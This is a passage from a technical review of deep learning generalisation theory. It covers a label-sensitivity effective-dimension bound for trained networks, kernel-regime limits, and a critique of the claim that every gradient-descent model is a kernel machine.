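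Nonlinear versions are harder to analyse because the gradient varies between inputs and the first fit may be poor. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that in one setting with Gaussian inputs, the share of M in the relevant directions goes to zero, even if M averages the gradients over unlimited fresh inputs. More data for step 2 would therefore not help. The result covers only the matrix from a single fit, so later rounds might still amplify a small but useful share. It also does not cover the case where step 2 reuses the training inputs, as the algorithm normally does.

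### Effective dimension at the trained parameters

*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a trained network by measuring how sensitive its predictions are to the labels. Let J_ij be the rate at which the prediction at x_i changes when the label y_j changes slightly and the network is retrained. The paper's effective dimension D is the sum of J_ij² over all pairs of training examples.

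For least squares on 768 fixed features, D is 768. For ridge regression, D is the sum of the squared shrinkage factors, whereas the effective dimension defined earlier is the sum of the factors themselves. The network that memorised 10,000 labels in a single feature has D = 10,000, because each prediction changes by exactly as much as its own label. Unlike the rank, D includes the effect of the labels on the features.

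Nobody has to retrain the network n times to find D. Under the theorem's assumptions, it equals the trace of (H⁻¹G)², where G is the average of the products of the network's parameter gradients at the trained parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised loss. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the expected gap between the loss on fresh labels at the same inputs and the training loss is at most

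√(8RDσ²/n) + 2Dσ²/n

where the loss is half the squared error and R is the expected training loss. D here is also an average over the noise. The proof uses the fact that a smooth function of Gaussian noise has variance at most σ² times its mean squared gradient, and the squared gradients of the n predictions add up to D.

For the 768 fixed features with n = 10,000, σ² = 1 and no missing component, the bound is 0.69, while the exact gap is 0.077. The bound is loose, but unlike the finite-rank theorem, it doesn't require a separate estimate of γ². Any detail that the features miss at the training inputs already raises the training loss, to which the gap is added.

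The theorem assumes that training ends at a proper local minimum of the penalised loss and that the predictions vary smoothly enough with the labels. It does not cover a network whose training stops early, or one that jumps to a different minimum when a label changes slightly. It also treats the inputs as fixed, so it gives no guarantee at new inputs. D depends on the trained parameters, so nobody can compute it before training, and a single trained network gives only an estimate of D's average.

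Kharel and colleagues also show that D is small if the parameter gradients fall into a few tight groups and the curvature of the loss is well behaved. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the groups correspond to patterns of active and inactive units. In one experiment with 2,048 inputs and 51,712 parameters, the inputs produced far fewer patterns than there were parameters, but this comparison exaggerates the result because 2,048 inputs can produce at most 2,048 patterns. More usefully, estimates based on the theory closely followed the measured gaps on synthetic and real data.

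Bounds that a user can state before training still tend to rely on a nearly fixed kernel. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which one regression depends on the solution of another. Its finite-sample bounds for wide networks hold only in the fixed-kernel regime, so they do not cover feature learning, which improved performance in the paper's experiments.

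### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that kernel theory applies even when the tangent kernel moves. Adding up the output changes in the earlier equation for gradient descent with very small steps, over the whole of training, gives

f(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_i a_i(x) P(x, x_i)

where f_0 is the initial network and P, the path kernel, is the integral over training of the current tangent kernel Θ_t. The coefficient a_i(x) is the average of −e_i(t), weighted by Θ_t(x, x_i), where e_i(t) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x_i.

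The equation is correct, but its coefficients depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark, whereas the coefficients in an ordinary kernel machine are constants. Suppose that −e_i is 1 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second. The coefficient is then 1 if, according to the tangent kernel, x resembles x_i only in the first half, and 0.1 if it does so only in the second.

This difference removes the main restriction on kernel machines, which is that constant coefficients confine the prediction to the span of n functions. If the coefficients can vary freely with x, almost any function f can be written as the weighted sum, since a_1(x) can be f(x)/P(x, x_1) wherever P(x, x_1) is not zero, and the other coefficients can be zero. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) notes that researchers still debate whether path-kernel models belong to a more general class than kernel machines.

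Domingos also gives a version that moves the loss derivatives inside the integral and makes every coefficient −1. The function that replaces P depends on the labels and errors of particular training examples, and it generally lacks the symmetry in its two inputs that a kernel must have.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) drops the assumption that training steps are very small and expresses the trained model as a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 steps that each use all the data, the sum has ten million terms. The kernels after the first step depend on the labels.

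Neither form gives a generalisation bound by itself, because both also apply to a network that has memorised random labels, whose predictions on new inputs are worthless. A bound would also require a limit on how much the path can change with the labels, or on how many different kernels training could produce.

The features in Domingos's analysis are the gradients of a predefined function. He concluded that deep learning relies on predefined features, but the gradients change as the parameters move, and the labels determine how the parameters move. The lower bounds for single neurons and parities apply to kernels chosen before the labels are known. Because a path kernel already contains information from the labels, it can avoid those limits, but the guarantees for fixed kernels do not apply to it.
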